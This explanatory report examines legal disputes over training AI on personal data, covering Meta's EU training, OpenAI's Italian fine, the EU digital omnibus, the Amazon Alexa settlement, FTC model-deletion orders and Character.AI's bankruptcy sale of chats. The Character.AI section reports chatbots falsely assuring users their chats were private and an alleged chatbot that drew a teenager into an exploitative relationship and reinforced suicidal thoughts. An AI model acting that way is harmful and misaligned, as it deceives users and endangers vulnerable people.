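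One exception covers data that people have obviously made public themselves. The Cologne judges applied it to users who post about their own health on a public account. It cannot cover what Ana's sister posts about Ana, since only Ana can give up her own protection. For such data, the judges borrowed from a 2019 ruling on search engines the idea that the prohibition takes effect once the person concerned asks for removal. The judges were not entirely sure of this, according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, and said that a full trial might have to refer the question to the Court of Justice.

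The solution is practical for a search engine because Ana can search for her name and see the result. She cannot look into a training dataset, so she would have to come across her sister's post, know that Meta trains on such posts, and ask in time.

The judges' main reason was that a literal reading would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in Europe. They thought lawmakers could not have wanted this, since the EU's 2024 AI Act recognises that such models need vast amounts of data and does not mention the problem. Their point about the consequences is fair, but six months later the European Commission proposed a specific exemption for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, which suggests that the text they were interpreting did not clearly contain one.

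### Rulings and rules since May 2025

The Cologne decision is final in the urgent proceedings, but either side can still bring a full case, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. Fuchs dropped his own proceedings within days. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an urgent application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because SOMI had waited too long for the matter to count as urgent. The court did not decide whether the training was lawful. Meta has therefore been able to continue without any court having ruled on its plan after a full trial.

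In October 2026 Meta announced new terms on AI training. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026) explains that people in the EU and the UK can object to certain uses of their information "for now". *Meta trener KI på brukernes innlegg og bilder* (digi.no, 2026) reports that, according to Norway's data protection authority, people can object but it is almost impossible to be sure.

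### Objecting compared with consenting

Consent and objection differ in what happens to people who say nothing, since only a company that relies on legitimate interest may include them.

Most users appear not to want Meta to train AI on their data. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany, which noyb commissioned from the Gallup Institute, 7% said they wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI. noyb has a stake in the result, and some of the other 93% may not have minded much either way. But asking for consent and letting people object would give very different results even if the 7% figure is somewhat off. Meta has not published how many people objected, so suppose that one user in ten did. Out of 1,000 users, a consent system would include about 70 and the objection system 900, at least 830 of whom would never have said they wanted it. The objection form would give the same result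 as asking only if 930 of the 1,000 found it and sent it in.

Objecting is also a weaker right than refusing consent. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people who object have to give reasons that relate to their own situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. In 2025 Meta promised to honour every objection, which is more than the law requires, but it could withdraw that promise for future data more easily than it could ignore a refusal of consent.

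The right to object is also "largely theoretical" once the data is in a trained model, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. Meta told the Cologne court that it would leave objectors' data out of later training runs, so that the information would gradually fade. That helps only if Meta retrains often and retires the old models, and it doesn't affect copies of a model that other companies have already downloaded.

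The judges called the form uncomplicated after looking at a screenshot of it. They also relied on a sworn statement from Meta that the form worked, apart from the usual error rates, and gave little weight to the individual failures the association described. They had no figures on how many users had opened Meta's email, understood it or reached the form. The DPC later asked Meta itself to supply evidence of this kind.

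### Whether consent would leave Europe with worse models

The best argument for Meta's approach is that it could help AI models learn smaller European languages. Much of the text on the web is in English, and what exists in smaller languages is often formal, such as laws, news and encyclopedia articles. Facebook posts show how people in Tallinn or Valletta joke, complain and recommend a plumber. If Meta had to ask first, few people might answer, and those who did could differ from the rest, for instance by being younger or keener on technology. If 7% agreed in a country with 300,000 users, Meta could use posts from only 21,000 people. A model trained on so few people might speak the language stiffly, leaving its speakers with a worse assistant than Americans have. Asking for consent would also not solve the problem of bystanders, since Meta cannot ask everyone who appears in a photo.

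The argument is much weaker for large languages. Meta has more than 200 million users in the EU, and 7% of 200 million is 14 million people. If error falls as a power law of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.1, training on 7% of the data instead of all of it would raise the error by about 30%, and training on half would raise it by about 7%. These rough figures probably overstate the damage, because posts are only part of what Meta trains on. Other companies' chatbots also handle German and French well without access to Facebook's archive.

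More than 7% of users might agree if asked, because that figure comes from a survey of what people wanted before anyone had tried to persuade them. Meta can reach every user directly, and it could explain what Maltese speakers would gain and put "yes" and "no" side by side, as Apple does for Siri. An opt-out system spares the company that effort. The burden falls on users who never notice the form, and on bystanders, who would have no form to fill in under either system. Targeted collection for small languages, perhaps with payment, would deal with the serious part of the language problem without including a few hundred million people by default.

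### What follows when a company trains unlawfully

The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (December 2024), which the Cologne judges cited repeatedly, also deals with models that a company has already trained. It first considers whether the GDPR applies to the finished model. The GDPR does not apply if the model is anonymous, which means that the chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, on purpose or by accident, must be insignificant. Regulators have to check this case by case. A company's assertion is not enough, since researchers have got ChatGPT to repeat people's contact details.

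The board distinguishes three situations. If the company that trained a model unlawfully also runs it, and the model still contains personal data, the regulator must assess whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful too. Meta would face this situation if a court ruled against it after a full trial. If another company runs the model, the regulator will look at whether that company reasonably checked how the developer obtained the data. A firm building a customer service bot on Meta's model would therefore need to ask about the training. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous after the unlawful training, the breach does not affect its later operation.

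That last rule gives companies a good reason to remove personal data, but it also lets them keep what they gained by breaking the law. A developer could train on posts it had no right to use, make sure that no personal data can come out of the model, and go on selling it. Regulators can still act against the original training by fining the company, ordering it to erase the unlawfully processed data or, if milder measures are not enough, ordering it to erase the whole model. American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models.

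The opinion gives companies little certainty about which of these to expect. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might". He suspects the vagueness may be deliberate and expects regulators to reach different conclusions.

### Italy's fine for OpenAI

Only one regulator has reached a final decision in a case about a generative AI model's data, and that regulator has since lost in court. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT in March 2023, after a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It issued an emergency ban and, in November 2024, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante found that OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT without first settling on an adequate legal ground and had not properly informed them, according to Nairametrics'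 *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on jurisdictional grounds on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had no office in the EU when the Garante began its investigation, so any national regulator could act. By the time of the fine, it had a European base in Ireland, and the Irish regulator normally leads cross-border cases against companies established there. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as one fine and "zero survivors".

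The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga point out, in an analysis reported in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. The annulment therefore does not clear OpenAI. But it shows how a company can gain from opening an office in another member state during an investigation, even if it had good business reasons for the move.

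Italian law allows appeals against such a judgment only on points of law, to the Court of Cassation. On its web page for the decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the Garante describes the text as "temporarily removed" and mentions no appeal.

### The digital omnibus

The European Commission has proposed adding an article to the GDPR that names legitimate interest as a ground for developing and running AI, with safeguards. The article is part of the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital rules. Taylor Wessing's *The EC's Digital Omnibus proposal* (2025) describes the original version of November 2025. Member states resisted at first. Latvia argued in March 2026 that a special rule for one technology would break with the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. In April the states' draft dropped the article. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively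 closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported this as final, but the article was back by October. On the 21st the Council, which represents the member states, adopted it as part of its negotiating position.

KIberblick explains that under the Council's text, a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. Sensitive data could remain in a training set only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. Ana would no longer have to ask before that duty applied, but the company would still have to find mentions of her illness among billions of posts.

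noyb's *AI* (2026), a response to the vote, calls the plan a "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail. That goes further than the text as KIberblick describes it, which still requires companies' interests to be balanced against users'. But noyb is right that the Council's references to the right to object and to technical safeguards mostly repeat existing duties. The Council has even retreated from the Commission's version of the right to object, which companies could not override, as the industry association EAIF (2026) noted. It refers instead to the ordinary Article 21 right, under which a company can refuse an objection on compelling grounds. A user's objection would then depend on the company's goodwill, as it does with Meta's promise.

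Supporters and critics also disagree about who would benefit. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, argues that legal uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe and that the article would remove much of it. noyb replies that most European companies have neither the data nor the money to use the new freedom, while Google, Meta and Microsoft have collected data for decades. Both can be true, because a clear rule helps a small firm train on its own customers' records but helps Meta, which has Facebook's archive, much more.

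The votes in the Council did not split neatly between privacy and industry. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports, citing government sources, that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb lists Germany among the supporters. Germany's main complaints were about trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment, so its vote was not mainly about protecting Facebook users.

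None of this is law yet, because the European Parliament has not settled its position. Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* from the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Ströbele Romero (2026) reported in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that the political groups were still far apart in early October. Until they agree, Meta's training in Europe rests on the existing GDPR, the Irish regulator's decision not to intervene, and an urgent ruling that left the hardest question, about people like Ana, for a full trial.

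## Alexa's voice recordings and orders to delete models

European regulators can order a company to erase an unlawfully trained model, and the US Federal Trade Commission has already made the companies behind a photo app and a weight-loss app destroy such models. But when the US government sued Amazon in 2023 over recordings from its voice assistant, Alexa, Amazon kept its models. It paid a penalty and agreed to delete data.

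### What Amazon kept

Most people talk to Alexa through Amazon's Echo smart speakers, which listen for a wake word, usually "Alexa", and then stream what they hear to Amazon's servers. The servers turn the speech into text and work out a reply. By default Amazon stores both the audio and the transcript, and it uses them for training. Amazon's help page *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy* gives the example of a customer who asks for the weather in Austin, but Alexa hears "Boston". A human reviewer can spot the mistake, and Amazon can then use the recording to train the model to recognize "Austin" in that customer's accent.

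Children are harder for Alexa to understand because their speech patterns differ from adults'. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), filed on the FTC's behalf, called recordings of children a "valuable data bank" for training Alexa. More than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender.

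The case rested largely on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a 1998 law that requires companies collecting data from children under 13 to get a parent's permission, delete the data when a parent asks, and keep it no longer than they reasonably need it. Amazon kept children's recordings forever by default, even when a child hadn't used Alexa for years. It said it needed them to answer commands, let parents review old recordings and improve speech recognition. The government replied that answering a command takes a few seconds and that the other purposes don't require permanent storage either. If improving speech recognition justified keeping the data, the legal limit would never apply, because a company can always improve its product further. That is true even though Amazon could fairly say that an old recording of a six-year-old still helps Alexa understand other six-year-olds.

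The government also alleged that deletion did not work as Amazon had promised. Until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept the transcript and continued to use it to improve its products. The text disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so it appeared to have been deleted too. Amazon also kept some users' location data after they had asked for it to be deleted. It found this fault in February 2018, wrongly recorded it as fixed that October, and was still discovering related errors in early 2022. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to Alexa recordings, though roughly half of them had no business need for it.

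No court ruled on whether these allegations were true. Amazon settled without admitting or denying them, but publicly denied breaking the law. It said it had discussed its COPPA compliance plans with the FTC before launching Alexa for children, and that it kept recordings partly so parents could see how their children used the service.

### What the settlement required

A federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington signed the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* on 19 July 2023. The $25 million penalty came to about $31 for each child's profile and was less than Amazon's revenue for half an hour at the time. Amazon must find child profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete their data within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep them. It must also honour requests to delete recordings, transcripts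 and location data. It may not mislead customers about any of this, and a vice-president must certify compliance every year for ten years.

The FTC announced that Amazon would be "prohibited from using such data to train its algorithms", but the order's only term on training is weaker than that. Amazon may not use the data to create or improve a model after it has processed the deletion. This stops it from training on a copy it failed to delete, as it allegedly did with the transcripts. But the same clause lets Amazon keep using any model it built earlier, so a speech recogniser that learned in 2018 from a transcript the parents thought they had deleted could stay in service. The clause also cites the wrong sections of the order, two on public notices instead of the two on deletion requests, though a court would probably read it as the parties meant it.

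Although the government had objected to indefinite storage, the order also let Amazon keep it as the default for children with active Alexa profiles, if the parent's settings allowed it. The order exempts recordings that Amazon can no longer reasonably link to a person, but only for adults, because it treats a child's voice as personal information in itself.

Amazon now tells customers on its help page that it may keep and use systems trained on their data after deleting the data. Amazon also keeps the transcript of a chat when a user presses thumbs-down, much as OpenAI may train on conversations that users rate.

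### The setting Amazon withdrew

In March 2025 Amazon emailed some Echo owners that it was ending a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings". With this setting on, the speaker turned speech into text itself and did not send the audio to Amazon. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the setting existed on only three models, for US customers with devices set to English, and that Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. That figure may understate demand, because most customers could not have switched the setting on. Amazon did not say what share of eligible owners used it.

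Amazon's stated reason was that its new generative AI features rely on the processing power of its cloud. This explains why the reply has to come from Amazon's servers, but not why the audio has to go there. TWiT pointed out that the old setting already sent the servers a transcript, and Alexa accepts typed requests. Some new features may need the audio to detect a speaker's tone. Maintaining a separate system for a small number of people also costs money, which may have been the more important reason.

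From 28 March, Amazon moved the owners whose audio had stayed in the house to "Don't save recordings". According to Amazon's email, which Gizmodo published, the company deletes their audio once it has answered the request but keeps the transcripts for 30 days, partly to improve its services. This changed little for training, because Amazon had already been receiving the text. But the owners lost the protection of keeping their audio at home, where Amazon could not misuse or leak it. They now depend on Amazon's promise to delete it, and the government had sued the company over broken promises of deletion. However, the 2023 court order prohibits false statements about deletion, so Amazon has more to lose by breaking this promise than most companies would.

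Suppose someone bought an Echo Dot in 2023 because of this setting, and accepted Amazon's terms on that basis. Two years later, they had to either let their audio go to Amazon or switch off the microphones, which would leave the speaker unable to hear commands. They had agreed to a product that kept the audio at home, and it is hard to see how that agreement could cover one that sends it away. Under the European conditions for consent, a company that changes its purpose has to ask again, and refusing must not leave people worse off. Amazon told these owners about the change without asking for their consent. It could have kept the setting on devices sold with it, or offered refunds. Companies can't support every feature forever, but they can tell buyers how long a privacy setting will last, as phone makers do for security updates.

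American law offers less protection against changes that a company announces openly. In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies against loosening their terms quietly and retroactively, citing its cases against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, and the genetic testing firm 1Health.io. Both had rewritten their privacy policies to allow wider sharing of data they had already collected. The warning hardly fits Amazon, which wrote to the affected owners, applied the change to future recordings and deleted the old ones. It also doesn't clearly fit Anthropic's switch to training by default, which the company announced and applied only to new and resumed chats. The warning offers little help to people who are told about a change but can't refuse it.

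### Household members who never agreed

An Echo sometimes mistakes another sound for its wake word and accidentally records a conversation. Amazon calls this a false wake. Evidence in a lawsuit by Alexa users and people who live with them showed that a device checks about 2.4 million times a month whether it has heard the wake word, and is wrong roughly once in a million checks. That is two or three accidental recordings a month in each home, or about 1% of all recordings.

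In *Order Granting in Part Defendants’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected the consumer protection claim of customers who had registered a device. Judge Robert Lasnik found that Amazon had disclosed most of the practices they complained about. He assumed that Amazon's statements about keeping and using recordings made when Alexa activated by mistake had been misleading for some of the period. But the customers offered no evidence that they had read the statements, so they could not show that the statements had caused their loss. The reasoning on causation is sound, but the result is awkward because Amazon can count an unread notice as disclosure even though customers who didn't read it can't claim that it was misleading.

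People who had not registered the device did better. Amazon claims its terms bind everyone who uses Alexa under the customer's account, but Lasnik rejected that for claims under wiretap laws, which prohibit secret recording. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up the Echo in their home, and Amazon could not show that he had accepted the terms on her behalf. One man who had not registered his device still lost, because he had bought it with his wife and let her register it for both of them. The reasoning in Tesoriero's case would help Ana if she told her sister about a hospital appointment and an Echo in the kitchen recorded it by accident.

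Tesoriero can sue only over accidental recordings made before she joined the case in 2021. Lasnik held that she implicitly consented to later ones because she knew about false wakes and kept living with the device. His ruling treats knowing about a recording as agreeing to it, although a person can't easily move out of her home to avoid her husband's speaker. Tesoriero and two others, from Florida and Maryland, can continue with their individual claims. In May 2026 Amazon was opposing an attempt to revive the customers' claim as a class action, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*.

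### Destroying the model as well as the data

A model deletion order requires a company that obtained or kept data improperly to destroy both the data and the model trained on it. The FTC's case against Everalbum shows why the agency began to think that deleting the data was not enough.

Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app. In 2017 it added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, so that users could tag their friends. According to the FTC, Everalbum said it would apply face recognition only if users turned it on, but switched it on automatically for everyone outside three US states and the European Union. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

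Meanwhile, the company was building face recognition to sell to other customers, including governments. Such a model learns to give similar numbers to different photos of the same person, so training needs several pictures of each face, labeled as the same person. Ever's users had supplied the labels by tagging their friends. According to the FTC's complaint, between 2017 and 2019 Everalbum took millions of faces from users' albums and combined them with public collections to make four training datasets. It picked sharp images of people who appeared in enough tagged pictures. It filtered only three of the four datasets to remove faces that its software judged to be under 13. Many of the people in the pictures were bystanders.

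Under the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the face data of users who had not agreed to face recognition. It also had to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2021). A company can sell a trained face recognition model without keeping the photos, so if Everalbum had lost only the photos, it would have kept the product it built with them. Other companies would have learned that they could train first and delete later. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" and criticised earlier settlements that had let offenders keep technology built on improperly obtained data. In 2019, the FTC had ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms, but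 that company had already collapsed.

The FTC used the remedy again in March 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Kurbo's app recorded the food, weight and activity of children as young as eight, and the government alleged that it did this without properly telling parents or getting their permission. The companies paid $1.5 million. They also had to destroy the data unless parents agreed to let them keep it, destroy any models or algorithms developed with it, and swear within 90 days that they had done so. This was the first such order in a COPPA case, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time*.

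Sixteen months later, Amazon kept its models in another COPPA case. One difference is that Kurbo allegedly had no valid permission to collect any of the data, while Amazon says it required parents' consent before turning on Alexa for children. Amazon's alleged violations came later, when it kept the data too long and ignored deletion requests. That might justify letting Amazon keep models trained on recordings it still had a right to hold, but not models trained on transcripts after parents had asked it to delete the recordings.

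### Why large models are harder to delete

The more likely explanation for the difference is how much Amazon would have lost. Amazon had sold more than 100 million Echo devices, and it used children's recordings to improve Alexa for everyone. An order to delete every model developed "in part" with the disputed data could have shut down much of the service, including for people who rely on it because they cannot see a screen or use a keyboard.

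The principle that an offender should lose its gains also becomes harder to apply as the improper data becomes a smaller share of the training data. Suppose the share is 0.1% and error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.1. Without that data, the error would be only about 0.01% higher, so destroying the model would mostly take away what the company gained lawfully. But the same data could matter much more for some users. If it included nine-tenths of the company's recordings of children, and recognition of children's speech depended only on such recordings, losing it would raise the error on children's speech by about 26% under the same power law. A regulator would have to know what the data contributed, and only the company has the records to work that out.

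Current methods for making a model forget specific data are too unreliable to be a good compromise, so the dependable way to remove the data's influence is to retrain without it. For a large general model, that can mean repeating months of work on thousands of chips. It is also hard to decide how far a deletion order should reach, because a developer may have adapted the model into dozens of products, used its answers to train smaller models, or released copies that other people have downloaded. The Amazon order's definition is broad enough to cover these cases, since it includes derived data and any service that the data improved, but the order applies it only to what Amazon does after a deletion.

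A regulator has options between ordering a company to destroy a model and leaving the model alone. It could require the company to retrain without the data by a fixed date, which costs less if the company was going to replace the model anyway. It could also order the company to destroy only the parts that depend heavily on the data, such as a version tuned for children's speech, or base the fine on what the company saved. All of these require the company to record which data went into which model, so an order to keep such records would be an inexpensive first step.

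### Rules and enforcement since 2025

The FTC has since turned part of its argument against Amazon into a general rule. Its revised COPPA rule, which companies had to follow by April 2026, prohibits them from keeping children's data indefinitely and requires them to publish how long they will keep it. The FTC also said that a company needs a parent's separate consent before it passes a child's data to another firm to train AI.

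In other AI cases, federal policy has moved toward lighter enforcement. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its earlier investigations and orders and to seek changes to any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. The Rytr case was about generated customer reviews, not training data, so it does not show how the FTC would now treat a model built on improperly obtained recordings. Everalbum and WW both agreed to destroy their models in settlements, so no judge had to decide in either case whether the FTC could force a company to do so. A large AI developer with a valuable model would have good reason to fight such an order in court.

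## Character.AI's bankruptcy and the sale of its users' chats

Character.AI, a service on which people chat with AI characters, went bankrupt in October 2026 and put its business up for auction, including the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts. In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the bankruptcy judge to keep certain data, and the models trained on it, out of the sale. They cited the FTC's orders requiring companies it had accused of misusing data to delete models.

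### From the lawsuits to the auction

Former Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. Its users create characters and often talk to them for weeks or months. The service had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who typically spent two hours a day on it, according to a court filing quoted in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

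Many users were teenagers. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, according to the opinion article *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026). Families of other minors filed three more lawsuits in September 2025 over suicide, attempted suicide and sexual content. That year the company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. Garcia settled her case in October 2026.

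On 12 October the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running under court supervision while it deals with its debts. It planned to sell nearly everything it owned "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy auctions often start with a stalking horse, a bidder who agrees in advance to a minimum price. Disney took this role in the bidding for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property.

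For the rest, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some debts. The firm was one day old. The attorneys general complained that its contract named no parent company or investors, and that Character.AI had told bidders about safety failures and legal risks it had not disclosed to the court or the public.

Smirks and Pangs won the 1 December auction with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney got its licence for $20 million, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The larger bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs is owned by a venture fund run by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Faisal's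 *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026). The judge has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December, and the company hopes to complete them by the end of the month.

### What the buyer gets

Smirks and Pangs would receive the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with users' information so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), each chat is tied to a profile, an IP address and, for users Character.AI flagged, a risk score.

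The sale to Smirks and Pangs excludes the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them. This is a significant concession, because more than 2.1 million accounts belong to registered minors and the attorneys general had insisted that any sale leave out children's chats. But a child who gave a false birth date may still count as an adult. In its announcement, the company also does not explain how it will treat someone who wrote to a character at 16 and is now 19, or what will happen to the data it does not sell.

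The models are a larger gap, because the buyer could get models built partly from children's chats without receiving the chats themselves. Character.AI acknowledges that it trains on users' conversations, and Kentucky's attorney general alleges that it used children's emotional disclosures to improve its model while concealing this. Jones reports that the company told its proposed buyer it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. With such records, the judge could at least ask which models were trained on children's chats before deciding whether to allow the models' sale.

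The known terms don't stop the buyer from training on the adults' chats. In *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, Rijo (2026) examined the contract that the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, signed on 16 November, before the auction. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after the sale, and Character.AI's assurances about users' consent expired at closing. The final terms may be stricter. Character.AI now says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to maintaining its privacy standards, but those standards already allow training on chats.

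TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) points out that the chats are valuable for training because they are long and emotionally candid, which helps a developer make a chatbot sound human and keep people talking. In some of them, characters drew users into explicit sexual exchanges. If a developer selected the chats that kept people talking longest without checking their content, a new model trained on them could learn to draw users into such exchanges too.

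### What users heard and how they could refuse

Character.AI's privacy policy contained the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but the company argued in court that the policy allowed it to transfer users' data to a buyer. These positions are consistent if "sell" means trading in data and a transfer means handing over the whole business. Privacy policies often draw this distinction, but a user who read the sentence would probably not expect their chats to be auctioned. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called the policy "ambiguous".

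Users who asked the chatbots whether their chats were private got a much clearer answer, but it was wrong. The Trustee's filing quotes a chatbot's reply that it would not share a conversation "unless you give the okay". In a test by two consumer groups, a character posing as a therapist said that everything would stay "just between you and me". Character.AI's possible defence, that a character's lines are fiction and the privacy policy is the real agreement, is weak when the question is about the product itself, because users have good reason to ask about a chat's privacy inside the chat.

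According to TechSpot, the plan gave users no way to delete their data before the transfer. The attorneys general said the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data or opt out afterwards. Anyone who objected to the sale had to write to the court in Delaware by 18 November, give specific reasons, and send copies to several sets of lawyers and an investment bank. The company published these instructions on its blog on 5 November but filed the signed contract only on the 16th, which left ordinary users two days to read the 60-page agreement and respond.

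### How the law treats customer data in a bankruptcy

American rules on selling customer data in a bankruptcy grew out of the failure of Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' information, then put its customer list up for sale when it collapsed in 2000. The FTC sued, then settled on terms that allowed a sale only as part of the whole business, to a buyer in a related market that would keep Toysmart's privacy promises. No suitable buyer came forward, and a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed.

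In 2005 Congress added a rule to the Bankruptcy Code for companies whose privacy policy, on the day they file for bankruptcy, prohibits passing personal data to unaffiliated parties. Such a company may sell the data only if the sale is consistent with the policy, or if the court approves it after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman and holding a hearing. To approve the sale, the judge must consider its circumstances and find that nobody has shown it would break other laws, such as the children's privacy law COPPA.

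The rule therefore protects customers mainly against companies whose strict promises were still in force when they went bankrupt. A company avoids most of the rule if its policy allows transfers in a sale of the business, or if it loosened a strict policy shortly before filing. This explains why the Trustee asked Character.AI to put earlier versions of its policy on record and to explain how it had told users about changes, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026).

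The Code also defines personal data more narrowly than European law does. It covers names, addresses, telephone numbers, payment details, and other information that would identify a known person or help someone contact them. A chat history attached to an account with an email address probably qualifies. A company could argue that the same history without the email address does not, even though the text alone may identify the user.

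The ombudsman advises the judge on what the policy allowed, what customers stand to lose, and whether other terms would protect them better, but cannot block a sale. On 30 October the judge, Brendan Shannon, declined to require an ombudsman but encouraged the company to consider one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). By 18 November the court had ordered the appointment, according to Nguyen's *Keeping Kids Safe* (2026), and the Trustee chose Lucy Thomson, a specialist in data privacy. She had less than three weeks before the hearing to review terms that changed at the auction.

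### The comparison with 23andMe

23andMe, which sold home DNA tests to about 15 million people, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its policy also allowed it to transfer customers' data in a sale, but stated that the policy would continue to apply to the data afterwards. Regeneron, a drug company, first won the auction with a bid of $256 million. After another round of bidding, TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, bought 23andMe for $305 million.

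More than two dozen states sued to prevent the company from selling genetic data without each customer's express consent. They did not win that requirement, but TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data and withdraw from research, email them before the sale closed, and set up a privacy advisory board. Most of the states then dropped their objections. California and a few others still objected, but the judge approved the sale in June 2025.

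These commitments are close to what Character.AI's critics want. But the attorneys general in that case could negotiate with a known buyer whose leader had run the company for years, while Smirks and Pangs had no record. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract Character.AI drew up for bidders left out all nine conditions the states had set.

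The 23andMe sale also shows the limits of a right to delete. Attorneys general and newspapers urged customers to delete their data, and about 1.9 million people, or 15%, had asked to do so by June 2025. That is a large response compared with most privacy settings, but the data of the other 85% stayed where it was, including that of people who had forgotten about the test or no longer used the same email address. A right to delete also cannot help the other people a customer's data describes. A DNA sample reveals something about the customer's siblings, and a companion chat may describe a parent's drinking or a former partner's affair, but neither sale gave these people a say.

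### Whether a buyer can inherit consent

Character.AI's users could not have considered Smirks and Pangs when they signed up, because it did not exist until 13 November 2026. They accepted a clause allowing Character.AI to pass their data to a future buyer. Tesla and most other companies that hold customer data have similar clauses, so avoiding such clauses would mean avoiding most online services. A clause that covers any future buyer would not count as informed consent in Europe.

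The case for transferring the chats anyway is that the service is worth little without them. A character without its chat history is no longer the one a user has talked to for a year. If the accounts could not move, the buyer would be paying for a name and some software, and users would lose what they had made. Character.AI relies on this argument when it insists that the deal is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Creditors also have a strong interest in the transfer. TechSpot judged that user data was the main asset left for them after engineers and some intellectual property went to Disney. People with unsettled legal claims against a bankrupt company are usually among its creditors, so a higher price can also help those it harmed.

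The attorneys general do not dispute that users may want to keep their histories, but they object that the contract would also let the buyer use the chats for anything else, or pass them to a related company or new owner without telling anyone. Their position seems stronger, because the buyer can keep the service running by storing the chats and showing them to the people who wrote them, without the right to resell them or train on them.

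The argument also applies only to people who still use the service. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users worldwide and 21 million accounts in the United States. Even if every active user were American and had one account, nine million American accounts would be dormant. Transferring those chats doesn't preserve a service their owners still use, though the chats may be valuable to a developer looking for training data.

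The price suggests that the chats are not worth much. Without the minors, about 19 million US accounts remain, so a bid of $32 million comes to roughly $1.70 per account, and that also covers the brand, the apps, the models and any accounts abroad. Character.AI had an enormous archive and users who talked to it for hours, conditions in which a data network effect should be strong, and it still failed. Lawsuits and the loss of its engineers must have lowered the price, so this does not prove that the chats were worthless. Leaving out the minors evidently did not deter bidders, since the winning bid offered more than twice the cash in the opening offer.

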